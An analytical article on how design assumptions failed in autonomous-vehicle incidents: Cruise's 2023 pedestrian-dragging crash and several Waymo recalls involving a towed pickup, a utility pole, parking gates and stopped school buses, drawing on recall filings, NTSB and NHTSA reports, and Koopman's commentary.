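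At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a red light at Market and 5th Streets, with the Cruise car on the right. The light turned green and both set off. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

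| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Its speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | about 17.6 | The software drops her track |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
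| 0.23 | not given | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | not given | Wheel-speed readings trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest |

(The first two speeds are Koopman's readings from a graph. The time at which the software dropped her track also appears in Luu's notes on the full report.)

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) between the first stop and the last, at up to 7.7 mph.

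Until the Nissan hit the woman, the software had correctly classified and tracked both, and it had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's, not whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other. This implies an assumption that a collision in the next lane will not send anything into the Cruise car's lane.

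Exponent's figures suggest that the Cruise car could have avoided her if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided contact by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that cutoff, when the Cruise car was about 23 m from the point where it would strike her. A car travelling at 17.6 mph (7.9 m/s) can stop in that distance by braking gently, at less than 1.5 m/s².

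The conclusion is easier to defend for a human driver. Exponent allowed two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least another 1.1 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds when only 2.9 were available. A computer should not need two seconds to react, but it has to treat a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake.

### How a frontal collision became a side impact

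After a crash, Cruise's Collision Detection Subsystem, part of the car's software, determined what the car should do next. According to Cruise's recall report, the response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

The subsystem could classify an impact as front, rear, left or right. It chose based on where the software had been tracking the object just before contact. The woman was lying so low and so close that the car's lidar could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the subsystem recorded a side impact although the front bumper had hit her.

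The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with her. The software ranked a side impact as less severe and responded with an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane edge, so the software did not recognize the location as a place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving off.

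One explanation proposed in the Quinn Emanuel report is that remote assistance staff, who respond to queries from a driverless car but don't steer it, had classed the crash as a "minor collision", which the car was designed to handle by pulling over. The staff can't have caused the movement, because the car was already pulling over when they connected. The meeting notes that Luu reproduces fit the timing better, since they refer to what the car detected and do not mention the staff.

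The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. The software stopped the car because it treated this mismatch as a malfunction, not because it had detected a person underneath. Without the mismatch, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) while looking for a place to pull over.

### "Pull out of traffic" as a domain assumption

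Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Stalled Cruise cars had already caused plenty of trouble in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged the company to get its cars moving again quickly. The industry calls the aim of pulling over a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. That definition focuses on the next crash, but the greatest risk on 2 October was to someone the car had already hit.

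In the K, S ⊢ R notation, the case looks like this:

- R: after a collision, the car does no further harm to anyone it has hit.
- S: if the software records a side impact, the car pulls over to the outermost lane; if it records a frontal impact with a person, the car stays where it is.
- K: when the software records a side impact, nobody is under the car.

(S is a simplification, because Cruise blacked out the details of how the impact location affected the response.)

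K can fail in two ways. The record can be wrong, as it was in October, or it can be right and K still false, for example if a cyclist falls against the door and ends up in front of the rear wheels. More accurate labelling of impacts would address only the first problem.

Cruise and Exponent both state that the software mistook the impact for a lateral one and that this led to the pullover. Neither states K, but it is an implied assumption because the pullover rule can be safe only if K is true.

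The broader claim that the software had no way to represent a person under the car is only an inference, though the evidence for it is fairly good. "Underneath" was not among the four impact locations. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The next day, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve pedestrian detection in places including under the vehicle. This evidence would also fit a system that could represent such a person but was bad at detecting one, and the redactions make it impossible to tell which kind Cruise had.

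### Whether better sensors would have been enough

The subsystem put the impact on the wrong side because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view, which is a reason to use better sensors. A sensor that covered the space just ahead of the bumper might have given the subsystem the correct position. The software would then have recorded a frontal impact, and the car would have stayed still.

There were other ways to get that result, and at least one was probably more reliable than better sensing. The cameras were already recording her legs, so the car had some of the missing information, but more data of the same kind would not have helped unless the software could interpret it. A correct map would probably also have kept the car still, since it was already in the outermost lane, where the rule required it to be. Cruise called the map error a contributing factor and "not a leading cause".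 That seems fair, because if the car had been one lane further left, the same rule would have moved it even with an accurate map.

Changing the rule would have worked without any new sensor. When choosing a response, the software treated everything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. Its unstable classification of the woman therefore made no difference at this stage. The software was already responding as if the car had hit a person, and needed only a rule that a car that may have hit a person stays still until somebody has checked. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

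Such a check could have been quick. According to Koopman's reconstruction, remote assistance was receiving video and sound within five seconds of the impact. One staff member later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited for the remote staff, it would have blocked the lane for a few more seconds. In a later crash in Santa Monica, which the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car hit a student and stopped in its lane. A remote assistance agent called 911 before directing the car to the kerb. That case was easier because the student had got up and walked to the side of the road, but it shows that a person can take part in the decision to move.

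### What the second recall changed

Cruise did not point out the dragging when it briefed state and federal regulators on 3 October, and California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them.

In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles whose software had contained the Collision Detection Subsystem at some point since October 2021. It updated the subsystem and wrote that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise did not explain whether it had corrected how the software located an impact or changed the rule about pulling over, so K may have remained after the update. The recall also addressed only what the car did after a collision, not the planner's failure to consider that the Nissan might hit the woman.

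Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case" the next day. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the full version of its filing, estimated that the old subsystem could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision by then would have been about 5 per cent at one per 100 million miles and about 39 per cent at one per 10 million. A single crash is weak evidence, but it fits the higher rate better.

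## Waymo's collisions with a towed truck, a pole and gates

Three of Waymo's recalls in 2024 and 2025 concerned collisions with objects in plain view, whereas the Cruise cars had only a partial view of the bus and the woman they hit. The Waymo cars hit a pickup truck under tow, a utility pole in an alley, and chains and gates across parking lot entrances. None of these collisions injured anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation that covered the pole and the gates. In a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), it described several of the objects as "clearly visible" and said a competent driver should avoid them.

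### A pickup that pointed one way and moved another

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was towing a backward-facing pickup through Phoenix. The tow truck was driving straight along the central left-turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. According to Waymo's *Report 30270-7013* (2024), a driverless Waymo car came up behind in that lane at 35 mph and hit the pickup with its front left corner.

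The pickup was out of line because its front wheels were turned. Waymo noted in the recall report that the rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle". A pickup towed backwards rolls on its front wheels, which can steer. When the tow truck drives straight, those wheels have to point along the road, so if they are turned by an angle δ relative to the body, the body settles at an angle δ to the road. With a distance *L* between the axles, the trailing end then sits *L* sin δ to one side. For a wheelbase of 3.6 m and an angle of 20° (Waymo published neither figure), that is about 1.2 m. Unlike an ordinary trailer, which has fixed wheels, this pickup could not swing back into line after a turn.

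Nearly all vehicles move in the direction they point, give or take a reverse gear. A simple prediction model uses this fact directly. If a vehicle's body is at an angle θ to the road and it moves at speed *v*, the model expects it to shift sideways by

*v t* sin θ

after *t* seconds. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s) and 20°, the expected shift is 5.3 m after one second, more than the width of a lane. The pickup's actual shift was about zero.

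Waymo has not published its prediction method, which is certainly more elaborate than this. But in its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), it wrote that the car mispredicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. It is therefore a stated assumption that the pickup's facing direction misled the software.

The pickup's angle suggests, but does not establish, where the software predicted it would go. The end attached to the tow truck was in the turn lane and the trailing end was in the Waymo car's lane, so the body pointed forwards and to the left. If the software predicted that the pickup would follow that line, or treated it as a trailer about to swing back into place, it would have predicted that the Waymo car's lane would clear. When a vehicle really is changing lanes, that prediction comes true within a second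 or two. Here it was still wrong a second later, and the software may have made it again. The pickup's earlier positions ran straight along the road, so, as in Tempe, the movement history supported the correct prediction, but the software apparently gave more weight to how such objects usually move.

### Why a second car hit the same truck

The tow truck did not stop, and two minutes later a second Waymo car, travelling at 23 mph, hit the same pickup in the same way (Waymo, *Report 30270-6878*, 2023). The trucks were heading south at the first collision and east at the second, so they had turned in between, and the pickup was still out of line.

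Both cars belonged to a fleet with the same prediction fault, so their mistakes were not independent. A situation that led the first car to hit the pickup was likely to lead the second to hit it too. Suppose, by comparison, that one human driver in a thousand would hit such a pickup. If two drivers met it separately and their mistakes were independent, the chance that both would hit it would be one in a million.

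Waymo stated that such encounters are exceptionally rare. The second collision is only weak evidence against this, since both collisions involved the same badly secured pickup, and Waymo had driven over 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall. But both encounters that Waymo disclosed ended in contact, so the risk may have been low only because few people tow a pickup like that.

A software update can also correct every car in a fleet, which is not possible with human drivers. Waymo began installing new software on 20 December 2023 and had updated all 444 vehicles by 12 January 2024. An update that takes weeks cannot prevent a second collision two minutes after the first, and neither the recall report nor the blog post describes any way for a car that has just hit something to warn the next one.

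### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger hit a pole in an alley in Phoenix. The Robot Report, a trade publication, described wooden poles along both sides of the alley, level with the road and with no kerb in front of them. Yellow lines marked the path for vehicles. The car was pulling over when it hit a pole on the right-hand side at 8 mph, and it was damaged badly enough to need towing. Waymo's *Report 30270-7794* (2024) records the location as within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car was designed to drive.

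A collision required all four of the conditions listed earlier from Waymo's recall report.

The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the drivable surface. Waymo did not define the term, but it evidently means a line that the car will not cross. On a street with kerbs, mapping the kerb also keeps the car away from every lamp post and hydrant behind it, without the mapmaker having to think about any of them. An alley has no kerb, and its surface is drivable from wall to wall except where there is an occasional pole.

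In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman argues that the map contained no error, because the alley really was drivable. But in describing the repair, Waymo promised mapping improvements to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles by including a hard edge. By that standard the map fell short, even if it described the road surface correctly. Waymo did not disclose whether the specification already existed on 21 May, so it is unclear whether the mapmakers missed a rule or the company wrote it because of the crash.

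The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", a term Waymo also left undefined. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car can ignore things like carrier bags. Koopman's best guess is that the software correctly recognised a utility pole but somebody had marked all utility poles as "OK to hit", though Koopman allows for other explanations. Waymo listed the low score as a separate condition, which would be odd if every utility pole had one. The score may instead have varied from pole to pole, perhaps because the software misclassified some of them as the flexible plastic posts that road crews put between lanes.

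A car that keeps to the middle of the alley passes between the poles. Waymo gave pulling over as its example of how a pole could end up in the car's path, and Koopman suspects that the car would have handled normal driving down the alley well. Pulling over takes a car to the edge of the drivable space, which is normally the safest place to stop, but in this alley the poles were there.

There was no other object near the pole that the car would have steered around. If a wheelie bin had stood next to the pole, the car could have avoided the crash by steering around the bin.

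This last condition helps to answer a question that Koopman raises, namely how a low score for a utility pole could survive peer review, simulation and road testing. A car can pass a pole safely because of a kerb, a parked van or its position in the lane, and the log will look just as it would if the software had recognised the pole as dangerous. Suppose that one pole in a hundred has no mapped edge, one in a hundred lies on the car's path, and one in ten stands alone. If these were independent, a pole with a low damage score would lead to a collision once in

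100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000

passes. (The figures are invented.) Testers could drive for a long time without seeing one. But in an alley the conditions come together. The missing kerb removes the mapped edge, the narrow space puts a car that pulls over right beside the poles, and garage entrances keep other objects away. The odds there might be one in ten or twenty.

In the notation of the first section:

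- R: the car does not hit permanent objects.
- S: the car stays inside mapped hard edges and avoids objects with a high damage score.
- K: every permanent object that matters is behind a mapped hard edge or has a high damage score.

The first half of K, that permanent objects stand behind a mapped edge, is only implied. The map repair supports it, since Waymo added the missing edges. But the mapmakers may have known about poles in alleys and relied on the score to deal with them. In that case the error was in the other half of K, and the belief about edges was weaker than the conditions suggest.

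### Chains and gates

A chain across a driveway contradicts a different assumption about the map, that a route open on the map is open on the ground. NHTSA began its investigation on 13 May 2024 with 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, which it summarised in *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). Ten days later, its letter to Waymo listed 31 incidents. According to Waymo, seven of these were collisions with chains or gates that happened between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo told NHTSA of nine more such collisions between 28 February and 11 December 2024. The recall report, which covers 1,212 vehicles, gives only these date ranges.

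In one of the crashes that NHTSA listed, a car leaving a San Francisco parking lot in March 2023 ran into a chain strung between a road sign and a temporary pole, and pulled the sign down (Waymo, *Report 30270-5318*, 2023). In Tempe that November, a car drove into a chain that closed off part of a parking lot (Waymo, *Report 30270-6838*, 2023). Both cars were moving at 2 mph. In Los Angeles in February 2024, a car going 8 mph hit an automatic gate that had started to close (Waymo, *Report 30270-7308*, 2024).

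Waymo named detection and response as possible causes of the 16 collisions but did not say which collisions each one caused. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, does not distinguish between the two. The two problems need different repairs. Lidar may return only a few points from a chain because it is thin, and better detection would help with that. But it would not help if the software detected the chain and gave it a low damage score, as it did with the pole.

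Moving gates are a separate problem. In December 2024 a car stopped at a closed gate arm in Los Angeles, waited while the arm rose for another vehicle, and then tried to follow. The arm came down on it (Waymo's *Report 30270-9561* (2025)). Waymo's *Report 30270-15671* (2026) describes the same thing happening to a car behind an SUV in Scottsdale in June 2026. Both cars reacted to the obstruction but then behaved as if an open gate stays open, whereas many human drivers know that the arm lets through one vehicle per ticket. This explanation is an inference from two short narratives, but poor detection of a closed arm would not explain the collisions.

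In its next letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA counted gates and chains that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, in the same category as signs and signals. A designer who thinks of a gate as a signal, and not only as an obstacle, has to consider whom it is open for as well as whether the car fits through.

### Collisions after the gate update

Waymo released the improved software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December. It wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, a more modest claim than Cruise's assurance that its bus crash could not happen again.

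In 2025 Waymo's cars hit chains at parking lots in Phoenix (Waymo's *Report 30270-11297* (2025)), Tempe (Waymo's *Report 30270-10891* (2025)), Los Angeles twice (Waymo's *Report 30270-11193* (2025) and Waymo's *Report 30270-11239* (2025)) and Austin (Waymo's *Report 30270-11805* (2025)). The Phoenix collision was in April, but Waymo didn't learn of the damage to the chain until 26 June, six weeks after it had filed the recall. In July a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove slowly into it, which looks more like a failure of response than of detection (Waymo's *Report 30270-11467* (2025)). In October a gate in Tempe swung out into the road and struck a car that was pulling away from the kerb (Waymo's *Report 30270-12044* (2025)). Including the one in Scottsdale, there were at least eight collisions.

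The eight later collisions are consistent with the update having brought a real improvement, because the fleet was driving much further. Waymo's total passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was growing by about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The 16 collisions up to December 2024 therefore happened in fewer than 100 million miles, a rate of more than one per 6.25 million. At that pace, the cars would have driven roughly another 100 million miles from July 2025 to June 2026, when four of the eight later collisions happened, a rate of about one per 25 million.

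But four is a minimum, because the crash form has no entry for a chain or a gate. Waymo files these collisions under "Other Fixed Object" or "Other, see Narrative", so anyone who wants to count them has to read the narratives. Analysts at NHTSA did this for all companies' crashes up to June 2025. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) reported 106 cases in which a driverless car ran forwards into something and no other driver was involved. Of these, chains, cables and ropes accounted for 12 per cent and automatic gate arms for 10 per cent.

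NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action. By then it had 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Voice of Nigeria's *US Closes Probe Into Waymo Self-Driving Collisions* reported that the agency cited the recalls and described the gate update as improving "detection and avoidance". Waymo therefore probably changed both how its cars detect gates and how they avoid them, but the agency's description doesn't show which had failed in any one collision.

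### What each repair does for the next unusual object

| | Towed pickup | Utility pole | Chains and gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 444 | 672 | 1,212 |
| Repair | Software | Software and map | Software |
| From first known collision to last car updated | 32 days | 16 days | Just over two years |

Koopman calls the map change for the pole "a workaround only", and it does leave the damage score uncorrected. But Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash, eight days before the first new software went out. A hard edge on the map also works however the perception system assesses the object behind it, so it would keep cars away from a concrete block or a tree stump in the same spot just as well. However, somebody has to draw the edge, so it does nothing for a pole that a utility company put up last week, and little for a chain that a caretaker hooks across an entrance at closing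 time. This may be why Waymo reported no map repair for the gates.

A software fix applies everywhere the car drives, but the hazards it covers depend on how the engineers wrote it. They could have raised the damage score just for poles. Or they could have made the car treat every solid object as harmful unless there is good evidence that it is not, which would also help with hazards nobody has thought of but would cause more needless braking. The Robot Report wrote that the update corrects the low score. In the recall report, Waymo promised only a better response to "pole or pole-like permanent objects", which suggests a fix closer to the first kind.

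Similarly, after the collisions with the towed pickup, Waymo may have taught its software about vehicles towed at an angle, or it may have made the software give more weight to how any vehicle is moving than to which way it faces. Only the second change would help with a car sliding sideways on ice.

Later incidents offer limited evidence of how far the repairs reached. In May 2024, four months after the towing update was complete, somebody filmed a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA added the video to its list, and in June it asked Waymo how the software handles objects that are normally stationary but appear to be moving. A rule about the angle of a towed vehicle would not help in that case, because the assumption at issue is that trees don't move. In August 2025 a car hit a fallen utility line hanging in its lane at 29 mph (Waymo's *Report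 30270-11546* (2025)). The line was thin and suspended, much like a chain, but it was a rainy evening and many human drivers would have hit it too. In June 2026 a car reversed into a pole in a Phoenix parking lot at 1 mph (Waymo's *Report 30270-15670* (2026)), which may have had more to do with judging distance than with damage scores.

The recall process did little to clarify what Waymo had changed. In *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo to amend its first filing for the towed-truck recall by adding details of the component and explaining how it had decided which vehicles were affected, but did not ask what the new software did differently. The investigators who wrote to Waymo that summer requested a detailed description of every related change to the system, as well as the decision-making behind each incident, and told Waymo how to apply to keep its answers confidential.

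## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's software either missed the poles, chains and gates that its cars hit or gave them too little weight. At stopped school buses, the cars often slowed or stopped as the law requires, then drove past while the bus was still signalling.

When an American school bus stops to load or unload, its driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a small stop sign hinged to the side of the bus. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver withdraws the signals. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* includes a statement from NHTSA that passing an extended stop arm is illegal in all 50 states, and that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023.

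### One category, two kinds of priority

Waymo designed its ADS not to impede "priority vehicles", and its recall report gives public buses and school buses as examples. This is sensible for a city bus pulling out from a stop or a school bus on the move, since one badly placed car can delay forty passengers. But once a school bus extends its stop arm, other drivers must stay still rather than clear its path. Waymo applied a rule suited only to moving buses to a category that also included school buses loading passengers.

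A school bus is also unusual because it is both a vehicle and a traffic signal. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA counted signs and signals mounted on school buses as traffic control devices, as it had done with parking lot gates. Classifying an object as a "school bus" identifies it, but other drivers' duties depend on the current state of its signals.

In recall report 25E-084, Waymo explained how a waiting car could come to drive on. The sequence was roughly this:

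1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car yields, the software predicts what the bus and other vehicles nearby intend to do.
3. From these predictions, it determines that the car may be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The rule against impeding priority vehicles now calls for the car to move.
5. That rule outranks the rule to remain stationary, so the car proceeds while the bus is still signalling.

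The judgement in step 3 that the car was in the way was usually wrong if it concerned the school bus itself, because a bus that is still loading isn't trying to move yet. The judgement could be right if another vehicle, such as a city bus, was waiting behind the car, but the car still had to stay stopped. Better prediction would correct only the wrong judgements. Waymo changed the ADS's priorities so that it no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a signalling school bus. This was the better repair because it covers both cases.

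### An old rule and a new prediction method

The rule against impeding priority vehicles existed before the fault. Waymo wrote that the fault appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software began to classify the car as impeding a priority vehicle while it was stopped for a school bus.

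Waymo did not explain what the new method predicted. To determine that a car is blocking a bus, the software presumably has to predict that the bus will move, so the new method may have predicted that a loading bus was about to pull away. The dangerous ranking of the two rules had done no harm before because it matters only when they conflict, and until August the software seldom or never detected a conflict at a stopped school bus. The ranking could have been in the planner for years.

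Tests of the separate modules would probably have missed the failure, because it occurs only when the new predictions and the old ranking are combined near a loading school bus. A test of the prediction module compares predicted movements with what road users did, and the new method may well have scored better than the old one on average. A test of the planner might supply the judgement that the car is blocking a bus and check that the car moves away. The planner would pass, since moving away is correct when the bus is a city bus.

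A test of the complete software could have missed the ranking before August. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old prediction method led to the judgement "in the way" at one school bus stop in 100,000, and the new method at one in 100. A run of 500 simulated stops would have had a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the ranking with the old method and a 99 per cent chance with the new one. A clean result in the spring would therefore have been weak evidence about the August release. A team has to retest an unchanged planner whenever it changes the module that supplies the planner's inputs, particularly in situations where two of the planner's rules conflict. The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release passed, so Waymo may have run such a test with simulated buses that failed to trigger the judgement.

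The same reasoning applies to miles driven on public roads. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman pointed out that Waymo drove most of its more than 100 million miles on earlier versions of the software. He argued that the school bus failures cast doubt on using those miles to predict the safety of the current version. As a general argument, this goes a little far, since most behaviour presumably carries over from one release to the next. But by Waymo's own account, nothing in the earlier miles indicated that its cars would fail around school buses.

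### Violations the recall does not explain

The main dates, mostly from Waymo's report, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | First release with the new prediction method |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds |
| 25 September to 14 November | 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
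| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo found the 22 September event through field monitoring, its own review of how its cars behave on the road. NHTSA opened its evaluation because of an event filmed in Atlanta on the same date. Waymo did not say whether these were the same event.

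The Atlanta car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. According to NHTSA, it stopped, turned slightly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, and then swung left across its front. On the way it passed the crossing control arm, a bar that extends from the front of the bus, and students getting off. It then drove down the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm. This fits Waymo's explanation fairly well, because a car in front of a bus can easily seem to be blocking it.

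Waymo's explanation fits other events less well. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, watched the videos from Austin, Texas, and concluded that the explanation "simply does not match up". Many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, and those that stopped and went on were generally not moving out of the path of the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin school district's transport director, also said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A driver at a stop sign stops, looks and goes, so software that treated a bus like one would produce the same stop-and-go behaviour without any rule about priority vehicles. Waymo's account comes from people who can read the logs, but it covers only cars that were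 "stopped or stopping".

The counts also suggest that the recall covers only part of the problem. All 519 district buses carry cameras, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that they recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the 19 violations fall outside Waymo's explanation. Some of those may date from August or early September, before most cars had the new release.

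Critics have been a little unfair to Waymo in counting its repairs. On 5 November the company told the district that updates were in place, and on 20 November the district replied that five more violations had followed. But the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November and the rollout ended on the 17th, so those five may have involved cars that still had the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the five violations don't show that the update failed. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but according to the recall report they were the same software, which was already in every car when Waymo filed the report.

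The violations after 17 November are better evidence. The district's total reached 24 by the middle of January, including violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Five of the 24 occurred in the two months after 14 November. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reported that the district, in its letter of 20 November, had calculated an average of 1.5 a week. Violations had become less frequent, although school holidays took up part of those two months.

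In early December, Hafezizadeh provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. Waymo later described its work with the district as gathering data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its engineers were by then also checking whether the software could recognise the signals, a different problem from ranking two rules.

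### The question on East Oltorf Street

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, according to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

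An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver then passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the driver behind it. Six vehicles in all had passed the bus, and there was no crash.

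School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings in its headline. The NTSB reported that the agent gave a wrong answer, but it has not yet determined a probable cause. Other possible causes are the software's uncertainty about signals that were on in clear daylight and the designers' decision to let an agent's answer settle the matter. The NTSB did not say whether the four drivers who ignored the bus added to the software's uncertainty or influenced the agent.

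In this event the car acted on an answer about the bus's signals, and nothing suggests that its software had determined that the car was blocking anyone. Changing the ranking of the two rules could not have prevented the event, because the rule that Waymo moved to the top, which requires the car to remain stopped, does not apply once the software accepts that a bus has no active signals.

### A human answer as a check

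The design is safe only if a "No" from remote assistance means that the signals are off. Waymo has not stated this assumption in any public document, but the car's behavior implies it, because the car had stopped and then left based on the answer.

Five weeks after the event, Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Agents do not watch the cars continuously. They respond to requests, usually within seconds, and then return to a general pool. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Waymo called the arrangement "a helpful safety redundancy" and wrote that the ADS can reject an agent's suggestion.

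If a remote agent suggests a path around a parked lorry, the car can check the path with its own sensors and refuse if a cyclist is coming. But the car asks whether a school bus's signals are on because its sensors have not settled the question, so it has much less to check the answer against. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on its inquiry into seven companies, observed that all seven had promised that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin event casts doubt on this.

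The same report discusses whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence could have contributed. Both seem unlikely. Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, which is short compared with how long the bus had been stopped. The agents whom Waymo allows to work with a foreign licence are in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan.

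Bayes' rule shows how much weight an answer deserves. Suppose that the software is 95 per cent sure that the signals are active, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that agents answer wrongly once in 20 times. A "No" is then 19 times more likely if the signals are off than if they are on:

19 × 1/19 = 1

After the agent's answer, there is still a 50 per cent chance that children are crossing. If the software initially puts the chance at 50 per cent, the same answer lowers it to 5 per cent, which is still high for driving past a school bus. These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer or how often agents make mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the software and the agent make errors independently. If the agent sees the same camera images, a strobe that is hard for the software to detect may also be hard for the agent to see.

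The car had already stopped, so only a "No" could have changed what it did. Asking the question at a bus whose signals are on can therefore only make matters worse. Asking is useful when the signals are off, for example at a broken-down bus, where a car without help might wait for an hour. Remote assistance at a school bus therefore serves mainly to save time, and calling it a redundancy obscures this. In Cruise's October crash, by contrast, a person's check would have come between the software's error and the car's movement.

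NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this in its information request of 3 December, nearly six weeks before the event. It asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which either the ADS or an agent decides that a car may proceed.

### Waymo's defence and the comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main reply is that nobody was hurt. It wrote in the recall report that the defect was not connected to any collisions, and that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people still worked fully while a car drove past a bus. It has also told reporters that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. The record supports the statement about collisions. But the stop arm exists because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for anyone to react, and even good sensors can't see through a bus. Claims Journal's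 *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions an Austin case in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. Its Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. The company told Fox 7 Austin that it was "invested in demonstrating exceptional driving performance" that exceeds that of human drivers. Koopman pointed out that Waymo was describing an effort and did not claim to have achieved that performance.

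Human drivers set a low standard, accounting for nearly all of the more than 7,000 violations the district has issued. Waymo received only 24, but it also has a tiny share of the cars. Koopman put its Austin fleet at about 200, which gives 12 violations per 100 cars, and estimated the rate for human drivers at about 1 per 100. Koopman's second article, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, described Waymo's record as perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

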